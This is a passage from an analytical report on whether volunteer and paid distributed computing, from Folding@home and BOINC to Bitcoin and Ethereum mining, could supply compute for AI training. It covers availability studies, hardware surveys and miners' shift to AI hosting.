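The project estimated all of these figures by multiplying a count of devices by an assumed average speed, rather than by measuring the operations performed. Volunteers' machines contact the servers only when they start and finish a work unit, which can take from tens of minutes to a few days, and nobody knows how many hours each one ran in between. Counting a machine that worked for one evening as if it ran for all three days makes the total too high. The assumed speeds probably make it too low. A GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, could reach 5 native teraFLOP/s, three times what the estimate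 allowed for each card, and many volunteers must have owned something newer. It isn't clear which error is larger.

Comparisons with Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, vary just as much. Shilov says Folding@home was ten times as fast, IPS News says more than seven times, and Zimmerman and colleagues say five times. They used different speeds for both machines. Summit, for example, scored 148.6 petaFLOP/s on the standard supercomputer benchmark but had a theoretical peak of about 200.

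The benchmark is also a harder test because the whole machine must solve one enormous set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, with its chips exchanging results throughout. Folding@home used 32-bit arithmetic, according to FAHBench, a program that tests how fast graphics cards fold, and its computers exchanged nothing with one another. Summit's graphics chips are rated at about twice the speed in 32 bits as in 64, which would put its 32-bit peak at roughly 0.4 exaflops. On that basis, the active volunteer network was only slightly ahead, at 0.53 exaflops. Merritt notes in *Virus War Goes Viral*, an article on Nvidia's blog, that Summit had already reached 3.3 exaflops on AI work in lower precision.

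Before the pandemic, Bowman conceded in WashU's *Computational biology project aims to better understand protein folding* that some supercomputing specialists might object to his calling the network a supercomputer. He defended the comparison only in terms of raw calculations per second.

### Servers and results

Folding@home could not use all the machines volunteers offered. About two weeks after the coronavirus work began, its servers were under so much strain that Bowman suspected a bug. He told IPS News that the servers had easily handled the first three- to fivefold rise in traffic, but struggled to write incoming results to disk at twenty times the usual level. The project had six servers at Washington University in St. Louis, where Bowman then worked, and others at partner institutions. For a time, the project stopped sending out work units. It also ran out of simulations to send,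 because researchers have to prepare each protein before anyone can simulate it.

Companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and VMware then helped the project expand its servers, and others donated storage. Even the best-known volunteer network needed help from large cloud companies to absorb its growth, although its work needs very little communication. A training pool that combined its results centrally would have to handle messages much more often. The headline speeds also don't reflect the shortage, because a computer that had returned one work unit and was waiting for another still counted at full speed.

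The scientific results were still substantial. Zimmerman and colleagues report a total of about 0.1 seconds of simulated time across 36 sets of simulations. Each set averages about 3 milliseconds and consists of many short runs. The project estimated that the total was more than 100,000 times the data in a typical simulation paper.

In the simulations, the spike opened much wider than experiments had shown, which explained how antibodies could bind to parts of it that had seemed buried. According to the project's timeline, laboratory imaging later confirmed the wide opening. Researchers also found more than 50 "cryptic pockets", hollows that appear only as a protein moves and that a drug might fit into. Folding@home also helped a separate effort, COVID Moonshot, screen tens of thousands of possible drugs against one of the virus's enzymes. By 2023 some of the resulting compounds were progressing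 towards clinical trials.

### After the surge

In April 2020 Kirk Pearson, who had kept a list of volunteer computing projects for more than a decade, told IPS News that Folding@home would inevitably lose many of its new members once COVID-19 left the headlines, but that many others would stay. The first part of this forecast was right. On 31 October 2025 the project's statistics page showed 12.9 native petaFLOP/s and 24.8 x86 petaFLOP/s. The x86 figure was about 1% of its April 2020 level and a quarter of the 100 petaFLOP/s the project had passed some years before the pandemic.

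The network probably lost less than 99% of its computing power. If the project still uses its old assumptions about speed, the 2025 figures imply about 6,400 graphics cards and 170,000 processor cores. Graphics cards have become much faster since those assumptions were set. If the average card now does ten times what the formula assumes, the network's native speed would be about 0.11 exaflops, a fifth of the three-day peak in 2020. This comparison favors the 2025 network, because the formula probably underrated the cards of 2020 as well.

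One team's records show the same pattern of fewer people with better hardware. *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), a thread on the AnandTech forum, reports that the team peaked at 1,481 active users on 19 April 2020. In January 2024 it had 83, who earned 27 billion points that month, more than three times what the whole team had earned in December 2020. The project awards extra points for fast results, so points overstate the growth in computing, but these few users with new cards evidently did a lot of work.

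Folding@home had an earlier, smaller boom after Sony put the software on its PlayStation 3 games console in 2007. In September of that year, the network became the first computing system to sustain a petaFLOP/s. IPS News credits the console with bringing in 15 million users. They can't all have been active at once, because a petaFLOP/s shared among 15 million machines is less than 0.1 gigaFLOP/s each, far below what the console could do. Sony ended the program in November 2012, but the network's speed still rose from 6 native petaFLOP/s in late 2011 to 9 in September 2013, because volunteers with graphics cards more than made up for the lost consoles. After 2020, no comparable source of computing power replaced the volunteers who left.

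Some of the departures began during the surge. The highest three-day figure, 1.01 exaflops, is 42% of the 2.43 exaflops in April's 50-day count. Both figures use the same assumed speeds, so more than half of the April capacity belonged to machines that had returned nothing in the previous three days. Some were waiting for work or running a long job, but many had probably left the network.

Folding@home gained several hundred thousand machines in a fortnight without buying any of them, while a new data centre takes a year or more to build. For AI training, the volunteers' short stay is a bigger problem than the network's modest peak. A company that wants to keep up with the leading models needs more computing every year, and these volunteers came for an emergency that they expected to end. Pande thought that cryptocurrency had already drawn some volunteers away before 2020 by giving people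 with powerful graphics cards a way to earn money from them.

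## Measurements and surveys of volunteers and their computers

Folding@home had to guess how many hours its volunteers' machines ran. SETI@home's organisers could measure availability more accurately, because BOINC runs in the background on every host and can record when the processor is free. *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson and Fedak, 2006) describes more than 330,000 hosts but does not trace how each machine's availability changed over time. Later studies did, and other researchers asked the owners why they took part.

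### How long a host stays available

*On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems* (Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson, 2008) reports data from a version of BOINC that logged the start and end of every period when a host was available, meaning switched on and idle enough to satisfy its owner's settings. The 112,268 hosts, about four fifths of them in homes, were available 62% of the time on average. More than 40% of hosts were available at least 80% of the time, and the rest were spread almost evenly between zero and 80%.

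Interruptions were frequent. Kondo and colleagues calculated each host's average unbroken spell of availability, and the median of these averages was eight hours. Javadi, Kondo and colleagues extended the logs to about 230,000 hosts and 102 million spells in *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*. Their total of 57,800 years of processor time averages about five hours per spell. This figure is lower because it counts every spell equally, which gives more weight to the machines that were interrupted most often.

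Javadi and colleagues also looked for hosts whose spells came at random, with no trend or daily pattern. About 21% of the hosts they tested met this description, and they sorted these into six groups. The table covers only these hosts, so it shows how much hosts differ but does not describe the whole pool. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

| Hosts in group | Average spell available (hours) | Average spell unavailable (hours) | Share of time available | Share of all available time |
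|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 133 | 12 | 92% | 1% |
| 1,516 | 90 | 17 | 84% | 13% |
| 3,863 | 52 | 11 | 82% | 25% |
| 3,328 | 31 | 12 | 72% | 16% |
| 3,348 | 16 | 12 | 57% | 11% |
| 23,494 | 5 | 13 | 26% | 34% |

Two thirds of these hosts worked for about five hours and then became unavailable for thirteen. The three steadiest groups contained only 15% of the hosts but supplied 39% of the available time, so a pool that accepted only steady machines would lose a larger share of its members than of its computing time. Steady machines would be difficult to choose in advance, because processor speed, time zone and whether a machine was at home or at work did not explain which group it fell into. A pool would probably have to monitor each machine for a while first.

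Average availability greatly overstates how useful these hosts are for tightly coupled work, which needs all of them at the same time. If ten hosts are each available 62% of the time, independently of one another, all ten are available together less than 1% of the time (0.62^10 is about 0.008). Larger groups have the same problem even when each host is more reliable. Under the same assumption, 300 hosts that are each available 95% of the time would all be available together about 0.00002% of the time.

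Kondo and colleagues simulated a job of this kind using the real logs. Each host had an hour of work and had to wait for all the others every ten minutes. They compared three ways of choosing hosts: at random, by past availability and speed, and by grouping machines with similar weekly patterns and similar speeds. Choosing by past availability worked badly once the job reached 300 hosts, because one machine that had been reliable for two months was almost completely absent during the simulated week. Grouping avoided that machine and was often at least ten times faster than the other methods.

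This simulation is the closest these studies come to neural network training, and it shows that careful selection helps a lot. However, the simulated job waited whenever a host was absent. Software that continued without the host, or gave its work to another, would lose less time.

### How long a host stays in the pool

Hosts also leave permanently. Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010), in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*, tracked 2.7 million SETI@home hosts from January 2006 to September 2010. The time between a host's first and last contact with the server averaged 192 days, with a median of 71.

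A volunteer pool needs continual recruitment to stay the same size. SETI@home had between 300,000 and 350,000 active hosts for most of this period. Hosts stayed an average of 192 days, so maintaining that number took roughly 600,000 new hosts a year. This is consistent with the total of 2.7 million hosts in under five years.

Hosts become less likely to leave the longer they stay. Heien and colleagues estimated the share of hosts still present after t days as exp[−(t/135)^0.58]. By this formula, 66% of new hosts remain after a month and 43% after 100 days, the length of a large training run. A host that has stayed a year has a 76% chance of staying another 100 days. An organiser planning a run of that length would do well to start with established members and expect to replace more than half of the newcomers before it ends.

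Heien and colleagues also found that newer and more powerful machines tended to leave sooner, and could not explain why. That would hurt an AI pool, which needs the best machines most, but the finding may partly come from the way they measured a stay. A host that joined in early 2010 and was still working that September counted as having stayed only a few months. Powerful machines were more likely to have joined recently, so their stays would look short even if none of them had left.

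### From rated to usable capacity

These measurements can be used to estimate a pool's usable speed by multiplying its rated speed by the share of time the machines are switched on, the share of that time they are connected, the share their owners allow, and the share of the work left after checking. According to Anderson, owners can limit BOINC to certain hours, stop it while they are using the computer, cap its memory and network traffic, or pause it at intervals to keep the processor cool.

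The 62% that Kondo and colleagues measured already combines two of these factors, because their software counted a host as available only when it was on and the owner's settings let it work. They did not measure connection time separately. Connection time hardly matters for BOINC, whose hosts can fetch work in advance and compute offline, but a training node has to be connected to exchange updates. The example below assumes a connection factor of 90% and starts with 10,000 computers rated at 10 teraFLOP/s each.

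| Step | Factor | Speed remaining (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed of all machines | | 100 |
| Switched on, and the owner's settings allow work | 0.62 (measured) | 62 |
| Connected | 0.90 (assumed) | 56 |
| Every piece of work done twice as a check | 0.50 | 28 |

With adaptive replication, which checks trusted hosts only occasionally, the last step removes a few percent instead of half, leaving about 54 petaFLOP/s. The choice of checking method therefore affects the result more than the hours that owners switch their machines off. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for a large AI site, the pool would do about 16 petaFLOP/s of useful work, compared with 30 for a data centre of the same rated speed. Waiting for slow connections would lower the pool's figure further.

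A loss of about half is small compared with the other obstacles. An organiser could offset it by recruiting twice as many machines, if enough suitable ones existed.

The 62% figure may not apply to a modern pool. It describes processors in 2007 and early 2008, when more home computers were desktops, and a graphics card may be free at different times from the processor in the same computer. Anderson's later estimates are about 60% for desktops and 40% for mobile devices. All of these figures come from people who had chosen to install BOINC, some of whom left a computer on just to run it. The computers of people who have never volunteered could well be on for fewer hours.

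### Graphics memory in home computers

The machines in these studies were very weak by current standards. The average SETI@home host in early 2010 had about two processor cores and 2.4 gigabytes (GB) of main memory. In September of that year, 24% of hosts reported a graphics card. These cards had an average of 0.66 GB of their own memory, and fewer than 2% had more than 1 GB. Heien and colleagues concluded that, in the near future, home graphics cards might not suit jobs that need a lot of memory.

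Graphics cards soon became common. By 2018, according to Anderson, volunteers' 700,000 devices contained about 560,000 graphics processors. Graphics memory has grown too. The best public record is the monthly survey by Steam, a large online games shop, which samples its users' computers. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 25.9% of the sampled machines had 16 GB, making it the most common amount for the first time, just ahead of 8 GB at 25.3%. The 16 GB share was 27.2% in a later edition of the survey.

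Training a large model can require more graphics memory than that. Pluralis-8B, a public training run in 2026, accepted only machines with at least 24 GB. Probably only a few percent of gamers could have met this requirement. TweakTown reported that most gamers had less than 16 GB in July, and after subtracting those with exactly 16 GB, fewer than a quarter can have had more. The share with at least 24 GB is likely far smaller, because few consumer cards have that much and most of those have been expensive flagship models. One of them, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, appears in 0.42% of the machines in Steam's later survey.

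The group is growing slowly. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs are the* (2026) reports that the 24 GB share rose by a quarter of a percentage point in July and the 64 GB share by half a point. The second increase is odd because ordinary gaming cards don't have 64 GB. Some of those machines presumably have graphics chips that share the computer's main memory, which is usually much slower than a graphics card's own.

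Small changes in the survey results may be unreliable. *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards in Steam*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Valve, which runs Steam, admitted the error early in 2026. TweakTown attributes part of the rise in 16 GB cards to better reporting of AMD models. HotHardware suspects a quirk in how Steam picks its sample, since older and cheaper cards usually dominate the results. The later survey supports that explanation, because the share of Nvidia's RTX 5070 jumped from 3.6% to 5.9% in a single month, far faster than people are likely to have bought it.

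If 3% of gaming computers had enough memory, 30,000 out of every million would be suitable. If 5% to 10% of their owners joined, the rate that proved far too optimistic for BOINC, the pool would gain 1,500 to 3,000 machines, of which perhaps 900 to 1,900 would be available at any moment. Methods that split a model across several smaller cards would make more computers suitable but require more communication.

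### Why people volunteer and how much they contribute

Surveys of volunteers might show whether more of these owners could be persuaded to join. Most only ask people why they volunteer. *Crowdsourcing for science* (Nov, Arazy and Anderson, 2010) also compared the answers of 274 SETI@home volunteers with records of how much computing each had contributed per day.

Volunteers who took satisfaction in seeing the project's findings published contributed more, with a coefficient of 0.18, although this motive had the lowest average score of the four in the survey. Enjoyment and reputation had no statistically significant link with contribution, and agreement with the project's goals was negatively linked with it. Nov and colleagues suggest that sharing the goals helps explain why people join, but not how much they contribute afterwards.

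Team members tended to contribute more (0.16) and long-standing members less (−0.27), perhaps because the latter were running older computers, though the study did not test this. All the factors together, including the number of computers a person had enrolled, explained only 21.6% of the variation in contribution.

The same researchers later surveyed a larger group of SETI@home volunteers and received 1,843 replies, a response rate of 22.1%. Support for the project's goals scored 6.25 out of 7, the highest of any motive, but had no significant link with plans to contribute more. Enjoyment had the strongest link in this survey. Nov, Arazy and Anderson (2014), in *Scientists@Home*, followed volunteers in three citizen science projects and found that reputation, enjoyment, shared goals and the opinions of friends and family were all associated with larger contributions. The results for enjoyment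 and reputation varied between studies, perhaps because some citizen science projects ask for people's own effort and not just their computers. An organiser could not safely base a recruitment plan on either motive.

World Community Grid's member study was much larger, with more than 15,000 respondents, but it relied on self-reported answers. Nearly 70% wanted to support health research, and 58% wanted to put idle computing power to use. Only 2% had joined to collect badges, the project's awards for work done, according to a member's post in *User Study Results*, a 2013 thread on its forum.

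People may understate their interest in such rewards. Few of the 407 Folding@home volunteers in another survey named competition as a reason for taking part, yet users of the project's forums responded angrily when it changed how it awarded points.

All these surveys reached people who were still involved, so they missed anyone who had never joined. The larger SETI@home survey, for example, included only volunteers active in the previous 30 days. Half of the project's hosts left within 71 days, so the survey probably missed most of the people who had ever tried the program, including those who could have explained why volunteers leave. The respondents were also an unusual group. In the World Community Grid study, about 90% were men and 36% worked in information technology.

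Volunteers' motives may not transfer to AI either, since people who gave computing to medical research or the search for other civilisations might feel differently about training a model that a company will sell. None of the surveys tested how many more people would join if they were paid. Most Folding@home respondents wanted no extra reward, but among those who did, the most common request was a tax deduction for their electricity costs.

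## Bitcoin mining as a record of what payment can build

Bitcoin shows how much computing payment can attract. Its miners, the people and companies who run the machines, receive newly created bitcoins for their work. By November 2026 those machines drew perhaps 18 gigawatts (GW), about 19 times as much as the computers at Colossus 2. But almost all of the mining machines are ASICs, which can only guess at Bitcoin's puzzle, and few are in people's homes.

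### How the puzzle works

Bitcoin is a public record of payments, and thousands of computers hold copies of it. About every ten minutes one miner adds a batch of new payments, known as a block, and collects a reward. The puzzle decides which miner that is. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) explains the process, which has four steps:

1. The miner's software gathers waiting payments and condenses them into a single 32-byte number.
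2. It places that number in an 80-byte block header, along with a version number, a fingerprint of the previous block, the time, the current target, and a 4-byte number called the nonce, which the miner can set to anything.
3. The machine runs the header (twice, in practice) through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit number called a hash.
4. If the hash is below the target, the miner has won and sends the block to everyone else. If not, the machine changes the nonce and tries again.

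Changing a single bit of the header gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to predict it, so miners can only guess. A modern machine tries all 4.3 billion nonce values in about 18 microseconds. It then changes something in the list of payments, which changes the header and lets it try every nonce again.

The difficulty measures how small the target is, and finding a block takes, on average, the difficulty multiplied by 2^32 guesses. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026. At that difficulty, a block took an average of about 6.2 × 10^23 guesses, which would use roughly $147,000 of electricity at the efficiency and price assumed below. Anyone can check the winning hash by repeating one guess. BOINC had no check that took nearly as little computation, and a training network has none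 either.

Every 2,016 blocks, Bitcoin's software compares the time they took with the intended two weeks and adjusts the difficulty to correct the gap. The set of blocks that ended on 27 November took 13.0 days, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%. The previous set had taken 15.4 days, and the difficulty had fallen by 9.13%. Machines can join and leave freely because this only affects how long blocks take until the next adjustment.

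Bitmain's Antminer S21 Pro, a recent mining machine, makes about 234 trillion guesses a second but, working alone, would find a block only about once in 84 years. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, whose server sends each machine an outline of the next block. The machines return "shares", which are hashes that miss the real target but meet an easier one. Shares prove how much work each miner has done, and the members divide the rewards accordingly. The server can check each share with very little computation. Mining needs no communication beyond these short messages between the machines and the server.

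### What sets the size of the network

Miners receive 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or 450 a day at the intended pace, plus transaction fees. The number of new bitcoins per block halves about every four years, most recently in April 2024. Adding machines doesn't increase the total reward, so each new machine reduces what the others earn. Miners keep adding them until they no longer expect the revenue to cover the hardware and electricity. Once they own a machine, they have reason to run it as long as it earns more than its running costs, even if they will never recover its price.

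In spring 2026, when bitcoin traded at about $67,000, 450 bitcoins a day were worth about $30 million. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, the price the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* assumes for its electricity model, that would buy 600 million kilowatt-hours a day, or 25 GW of continuous power. Miners as a group could not use more than this for long without spending more on electricity than they earned. They should use less, since they also pay for machines, buildings and staff. A network making 10^21 guesses (one zettahash) a second would draw 17 GW if its machines used 17 joules per trillion guesses (one terahash).

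By 27 November 2026 the price had fallen to $59,864 and fees added only 0.61%, so daily revenue was about $27.1 million, or $10 billion a year. That lowers the ceiling to 22.6 GW. According to BTC Mining Markets, the hash rate was 1,038.6 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10^18 guesses), which comes to 17.7 GW at the same efficiency.

| Estimate | Power (GW) | Electricity per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
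| Ceiling at $67,000 per bitcoin | 25.1 | 220 |
| One zettahash per second at 17 joules per terahash | 17.0 | 149 |
| Ceiling on 27 November 2026 | 22.6 | 198 |
| Hash rate of 27 November 2026 at 17 joules per terahash | 17.7 | 155 |
| Cambridge survey estimate, June 2024 | 15.8 | 138 |

The figure of 17 joules per terahash is a reasonable assumption. The 49 mining firms in the Cambridge survey averaged 28.2 joules per terahash in June 2024, 24% less than a year earlier. Two more years at that pace would bring the average to about 16. The average must have fallen considerably in any case, because at late November's revenue a machine using more than about 22 joules per terahash would lose money with electricity at $0.05.

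Nobody can meter the whole network, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calculates three estimates of its power use. It gets the lowest by assuming that every miner uses the most efficient machine on sale, and the highest by assuming that every miner uses the least efficient one that still covers its electricity costs. Its best guess is based on a mix of profitable models, weighted towards newer ones, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads. Adding the same 10% would raise the November estimate to 19.4 GW.

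These estimates can be quite inaccurate. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explained that the model had sometimes overestimated consumption. The correction lowered its figures from 104 to 89 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2021 and from 105 to about 96 TWh for 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin network has its first quarterly hashrate drop since 2020* (2026) still gives a peak of 204 TWh around 2022, more than twice the corrected figure for that year.

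Revenue limits what miners can spend, but the hash rate also depends on how good their machines are. At the end of 2024, with bitcoin at $93,390, miners earned about $42 million a day and the network computed 796 exahashes per second. By late November 2026 they earned 36% less, yet the hash rate was 30% higher.

Miners were probably not earning enough to replace their machines. Surveyed firms put their costs in 2024 at $55.50 per megawatt-hour, including overheads but not hardware. At 17.7 GW, that comes to $23.5 million a day, which would leave miners about $3.6 million of their daily revenue, or $1.3 billion a year. Matching the November hash rate would take 4.4 million S21 Pros, which would cost $28 billion at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's quoted price of $6,318 each. Even if prices have since halved, miners would need about ten years to earn back the cost. Much of the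 network in late 2026 therefore existed because of the revenue miners had expected when they bought their machines.

### From home processors to a zettahash

Early Bitcoin miners used the same kind of machines that volunteers lent to SETI@home. At the end of 2009 the whole network made about 8 million guesses a second, a quarter of what one fast desktop processor could do two years later. Miners were using graphics cards by October 2010, and in 2011 they began using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange for a particular task. The first ASICs reached customers in 2013, and the network's hash rate rose more than 400-fold that year.

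| Date | Hash rate (guesses per second) | Leading hardware |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 8 × 10^6 | Home processors |
| End of 2010 | 1.2 × 10^11 | Graphics cards |
| End of 2012 | 2.3 × 10^13 | Graphics cards and FPGAs |
| End of 2013 | 1.0 × 10^16 | First ASICs |
| End of 2016 | 2.4 × 10^18 | ASICs |
| End of 2020 | 1.4 × 10^20 | ASICs |
| End of 2024 | 8.0 × 10^20 | ASICs |
| Peak, October 2025 | 1.16 × 10^21 | ASICs |
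| 12 May 2026 | 9.6 × 10^20 | ASICs |
| 23 November 2026 | 1.03 × 10^21 | ASICs |

Analysts estimate Bitcoin's hash rate from the mining difficulty and the time between blocks. Random variation in block times shifts an estimate based on 2,016 blocks by about 2%, so these estimates are far more reliable than the speeds published for volunteer networks.

The network passed one exahash per second in 2016 and one zettahash in September 2025. Most of this thousandfold growth came after ASICs had taken over, but the number of machines grew far less, because each generation of chips was faster. One S21 Pro makes as many guesses as seven million of the desktop processors mentioned above. If the network consisted entirely of S21 Pros, it would have 4.4 million machines, only a few times the million devices that joined Folding@home in 2020, but each would draw about 3.5 kilowatts around the clock.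 Payment seems to have attracted a great deal of capital and electricity without bringing in a vastly larger number of machines.

### The fall of 2026

The seven-day average of Bitcoin's hashrate peaked near 1,157 exahashes per second in October 2025. *The 2026 Hashrate Contraction* (nicosmid, 2026), a newsletter article on mining, reports that the hashrate fell from 1,070 exahashes per second at the start of 2026 to 964 by 12 May. In each of the six previous years, it had risen by between 26 and 288 exahashes per second.

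A month later, in mid-June, difficulty reached its low of 124.93 trillion, about 20% below its October 2025 record, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). That implies a hash rate of about 894 exahashes per second. Difficulty climbed back to 148.36 trillion in October but was still below the record on 7 November, 374 days after the peak. In late November the hash rate was about 8% lower than a year before, the first yearly fall since 2021, according to figures from the analysis firm Glassnode in 品傳媒's Taiwanese news report *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026).

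Sources disagree about the cause. Glassnode attributes the fall to the lower bitcoin price, which led miners to switch off their less efficient machines. Tom's Hardware, following CoinDesk, attributes most of the first quarter's fall to the conflict with Iran, which pushed up energy prices. It puts the cost of producing a bitcoin at about $88,000, when the selling price was $66,700. nicosmid attributes the fall mainly to AI companies' demand for the power and sites that miners control.

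All three probably contributed, but AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Cointelegraph's *Public Bitcoin miners cut hashrate 13.4% as AI infrastructure revenue grows* (2026) reports that the combined hashrate of a group of publicly listed miners fell from 368.3 exahashes per second in the last quarter of 2025 to 319 in the second quarter of 2026. These firms are the ones most visibly moving into AI, but they account for less than half of the network's loss over that period. Falling mining revenue seems a better explanation for the rest.

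### Why open entry did not keep mining scattered

Anyone can still start mining without permission, but all miners compete for the same reward, so those with the cheapest electricity and the newest machines have the advantage. At late November's prices, an S21 Pro earned about $6.10 a day and used 84 kilowatt-hours. An industrial site paying $0.05 per kilowatt-hour would spend $4.20 on power and keep $1.90. A household paying $0.15 would spend $12.60 and lose $6.50.

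Industrial firms clearly run much of the Bitcoin network, though there is no good count of home miners. The 49 firms in the Cambridge survey ran 48% of the hash rate in June 2024 and had 7.3 gigawatts of power capacity, an average of about 150 megawatts each. Two fifths of those firms were listed on stock exchanges. The listed miners that Cointelegraph covers ran about a third of the hash rate in the second quarter of 2026.

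Mining pools are even more concentrated. In the second half of 2024, Foundry had 35.8% of the hash rate, Antpool 19.5%, ViaBTC 13.5% and F2Pool 9.4%, for a total of about 78%. The true concentration may be higher because some smaller pools appear to use block templates from a larger one. A few pool operators therefore have a lot of influence over which payments enter the record, though less than if they owned the machines, because miners can switch pools almost at once.

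The split by country is less certain. The United States had 75.4% of the activity in the Cambridge survey, followed by Canada with 7.1% and Paraguay with 3.4%. However, American firms were more willing to respond, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites another estimate that puts the US share at only 36%. The survey recorded no activity in China, although some miners reportedly still operate there. The supply of machines is the most concentrated part of all. Bitmain made 82% of the surveyed firms' equipment, and the top three manufacturers together made more than 99%.

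Even this concentrated network proved hard to shut down. China was the centre of mining until its government banned it in 2021. nicosmid reports that the hash rate fell by nearly 40% within weeks. Owners shipped their machines abroad, mostly to the United States, and the mining difficulty regained its old peak after 253 days. The hash rate ended the year 18% higher than it began. Mining is unusually easy to move, because an ASIC fits in a crate and can work anywhere with cheap power and a modest internet connection. A training pool that depended on fast links between its nodes could relocate to fewer places.

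### Why a hash rate has no value in FLOP

SHA-256 works on 32-bit whole numbers. It rotates and shifts their bits, combines them with logical operations such as AND and exclusive OR, and adds them together. A Bitcoin ASIC has circuits only for these steps, none of which is a floating-point operation, so its speed in FLOP/s is zero.

An ordinary processor can do both floating-point arithmetic and Bitcoin's guessing, so its speed at each gives a rough way to convert FLOP/s into guesses per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used this method to estimate whether supercomputers could overpower Bitcoin. It chose an Intel desktop processor that makes 33 million guesses a second and runs at about 123 gigaFLOP/s, which gives some 3,700 FLOP/s for each guess per second. At that ratio, the world's 500 fastest supercomputers could together make 4.7 × 10^15 guesses a second, or 0.0006%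 of Bitcoin's hash rate at the end of 2024. The centre warns that this is very approximate, since many supercomputers contain graphics chips that hash much faster than ordinary processors, but the gap is so wide that the supercomputers still could not overpower Bitcoin.

Applying the ratio in reverse would give Bitcoin a speed of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP/s in November 2026, about 1,300 times the rated speed of Colossus 2. That is the speed of a hypothetical collection of old Intel processors large enough to match Bitcoin's guessing rate. The actual mining machines could not contribute any computation to training.

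Electricity is a better basis for comparison. At the efficiency of the chips in Colossus 2, Bitcoin's 17.7 GW would power the equivalent of about 28 million H100s, more than the world's stock of AI computing at the end of 2025. Bitcoin's payments could not have bought that much AI hardware, though, because an S21 Pro mining machine costs about $1,800 per kilowatt of power it draws, and AI equipment costs many times more. The comparison shows how much electricity a token can bring into use, but gives only a loose upper limit on the AI computing that the same payments would support.

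### Miners become hosts for AI

AI companies do want the sites where ASICs run, because miners already have land, permits, buildings and large grid connections, which can take years to arrange. The grid connections and land are as useful for AI as for mining. The cooling systems can be partly reused, although racks of AI chips usually need more intensive cooling than mining machines do. The ASICs themselves have to be removed. nicosmid reports that IREN, one of the mining firms switching to AI, wrote off $140.4 million, mostly for retired mining equipment.

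Miners have shifted quickly from Bitcoin to AI. In June 2024 the surveyed firms used 98.5% of their power capacity for Bitcoin and less than 0.5% for AI and other high-performance computing. By April 2026 listed miners were on course to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026). Several already did, as the table shows. For Core Scientific's third quarter, the final column covers everything other than hosting.

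| Company | Quarter of 2026 | AI and hosting revenue ($ million) | Mining revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Second | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Core Scientific | Second | 136.7 | 27.5 |
| Core Scientific | Third | 215.4 | at most 17.5 |
| IREN | Third | 200 | 28 |

Core Scientific mainly rents out space and power to customers who install their own chips. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) reports that this business brought in only $15 million in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the company was charging customers for 485 megawatts, about half the power of the computers at Colossus 2. IREN runs AI chips itself. NewsBTC's *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud Sales Nearly Triple* (2026) reports that the company's AI revenue had been $71 million in the previous quarter and that its signed contracts are worth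 $20.3 billion in future revenue.

Other miners have signed contracts of similar size. Hut 8 is turning its Beacon Point mining site into an AI data centre under a 15-year lease worth a reported $9.8 billion. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher, which dropped "Mining" from its name, received its first revenue from AI leases in the third quarter of 2026. These sums cover many years, and the companies will receive them only if they finish the buildings and their customers keep paying. IREN has already moved one major target from the end of 2026 to early 2027.

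Conversion is also expensive. Core Scientific's capital spending was $985 million in the third quarter, more than four times its revenue. The cost helps explain why some miners have stayed with Bitcoin. Bitdeer, which makes its own ASICs, raised its hash rate by 44% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) reports that the company, including joint operations, mined 248% more bitcoins in the third quarter than a year before, but that its quarterly loss grew from $30.1 million to $125.5 million.

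The converted sites are unlikely to help a scattered training pool. They become ordinary data centres with a few large customers, such as Microsoft at IREN's Horizon 1, who pay in dollars and reserve the capacity for years. A pool that wanted the same power would have to outbid them.

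## Paid pools of graphics cards: Ethereum and its successors

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, paid its miners $18 billion in 2021, compared with $17 billion for Bitcoin's miners, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022). Most Ethereum miners used ordinary graphics cards, which can also run neural networks, so Ethereum is a much closer precedent for a pool of AI hardware than Bitcoin is. Ethereum mining also ended all at once, on 15 September 2022, so we can see what the owners did with their cards once the payments stopped.

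### A puzzle limited by memory

Ethereum's designers wanted people at home to be able to compete with industrial miners, so they chose a puzzle that an ASIC could not easily speed up. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, each guess requires 64 reads of 128 bytes from a large data set, and the location of each read depends on the result of the one before. A guess therefore moves 8,192 bytes through memory but requires little arithmetic.

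The data set started at about 1.1 GB and grew by 8.4 MB every 30,000 blocks. Around the end of 2020, it became too large for cards with 4 GB of memory. The last mined block was number 15,537,393, according to f2pool (2022), the mining pool that found it, so the data set had reached 5.4 GB by then.

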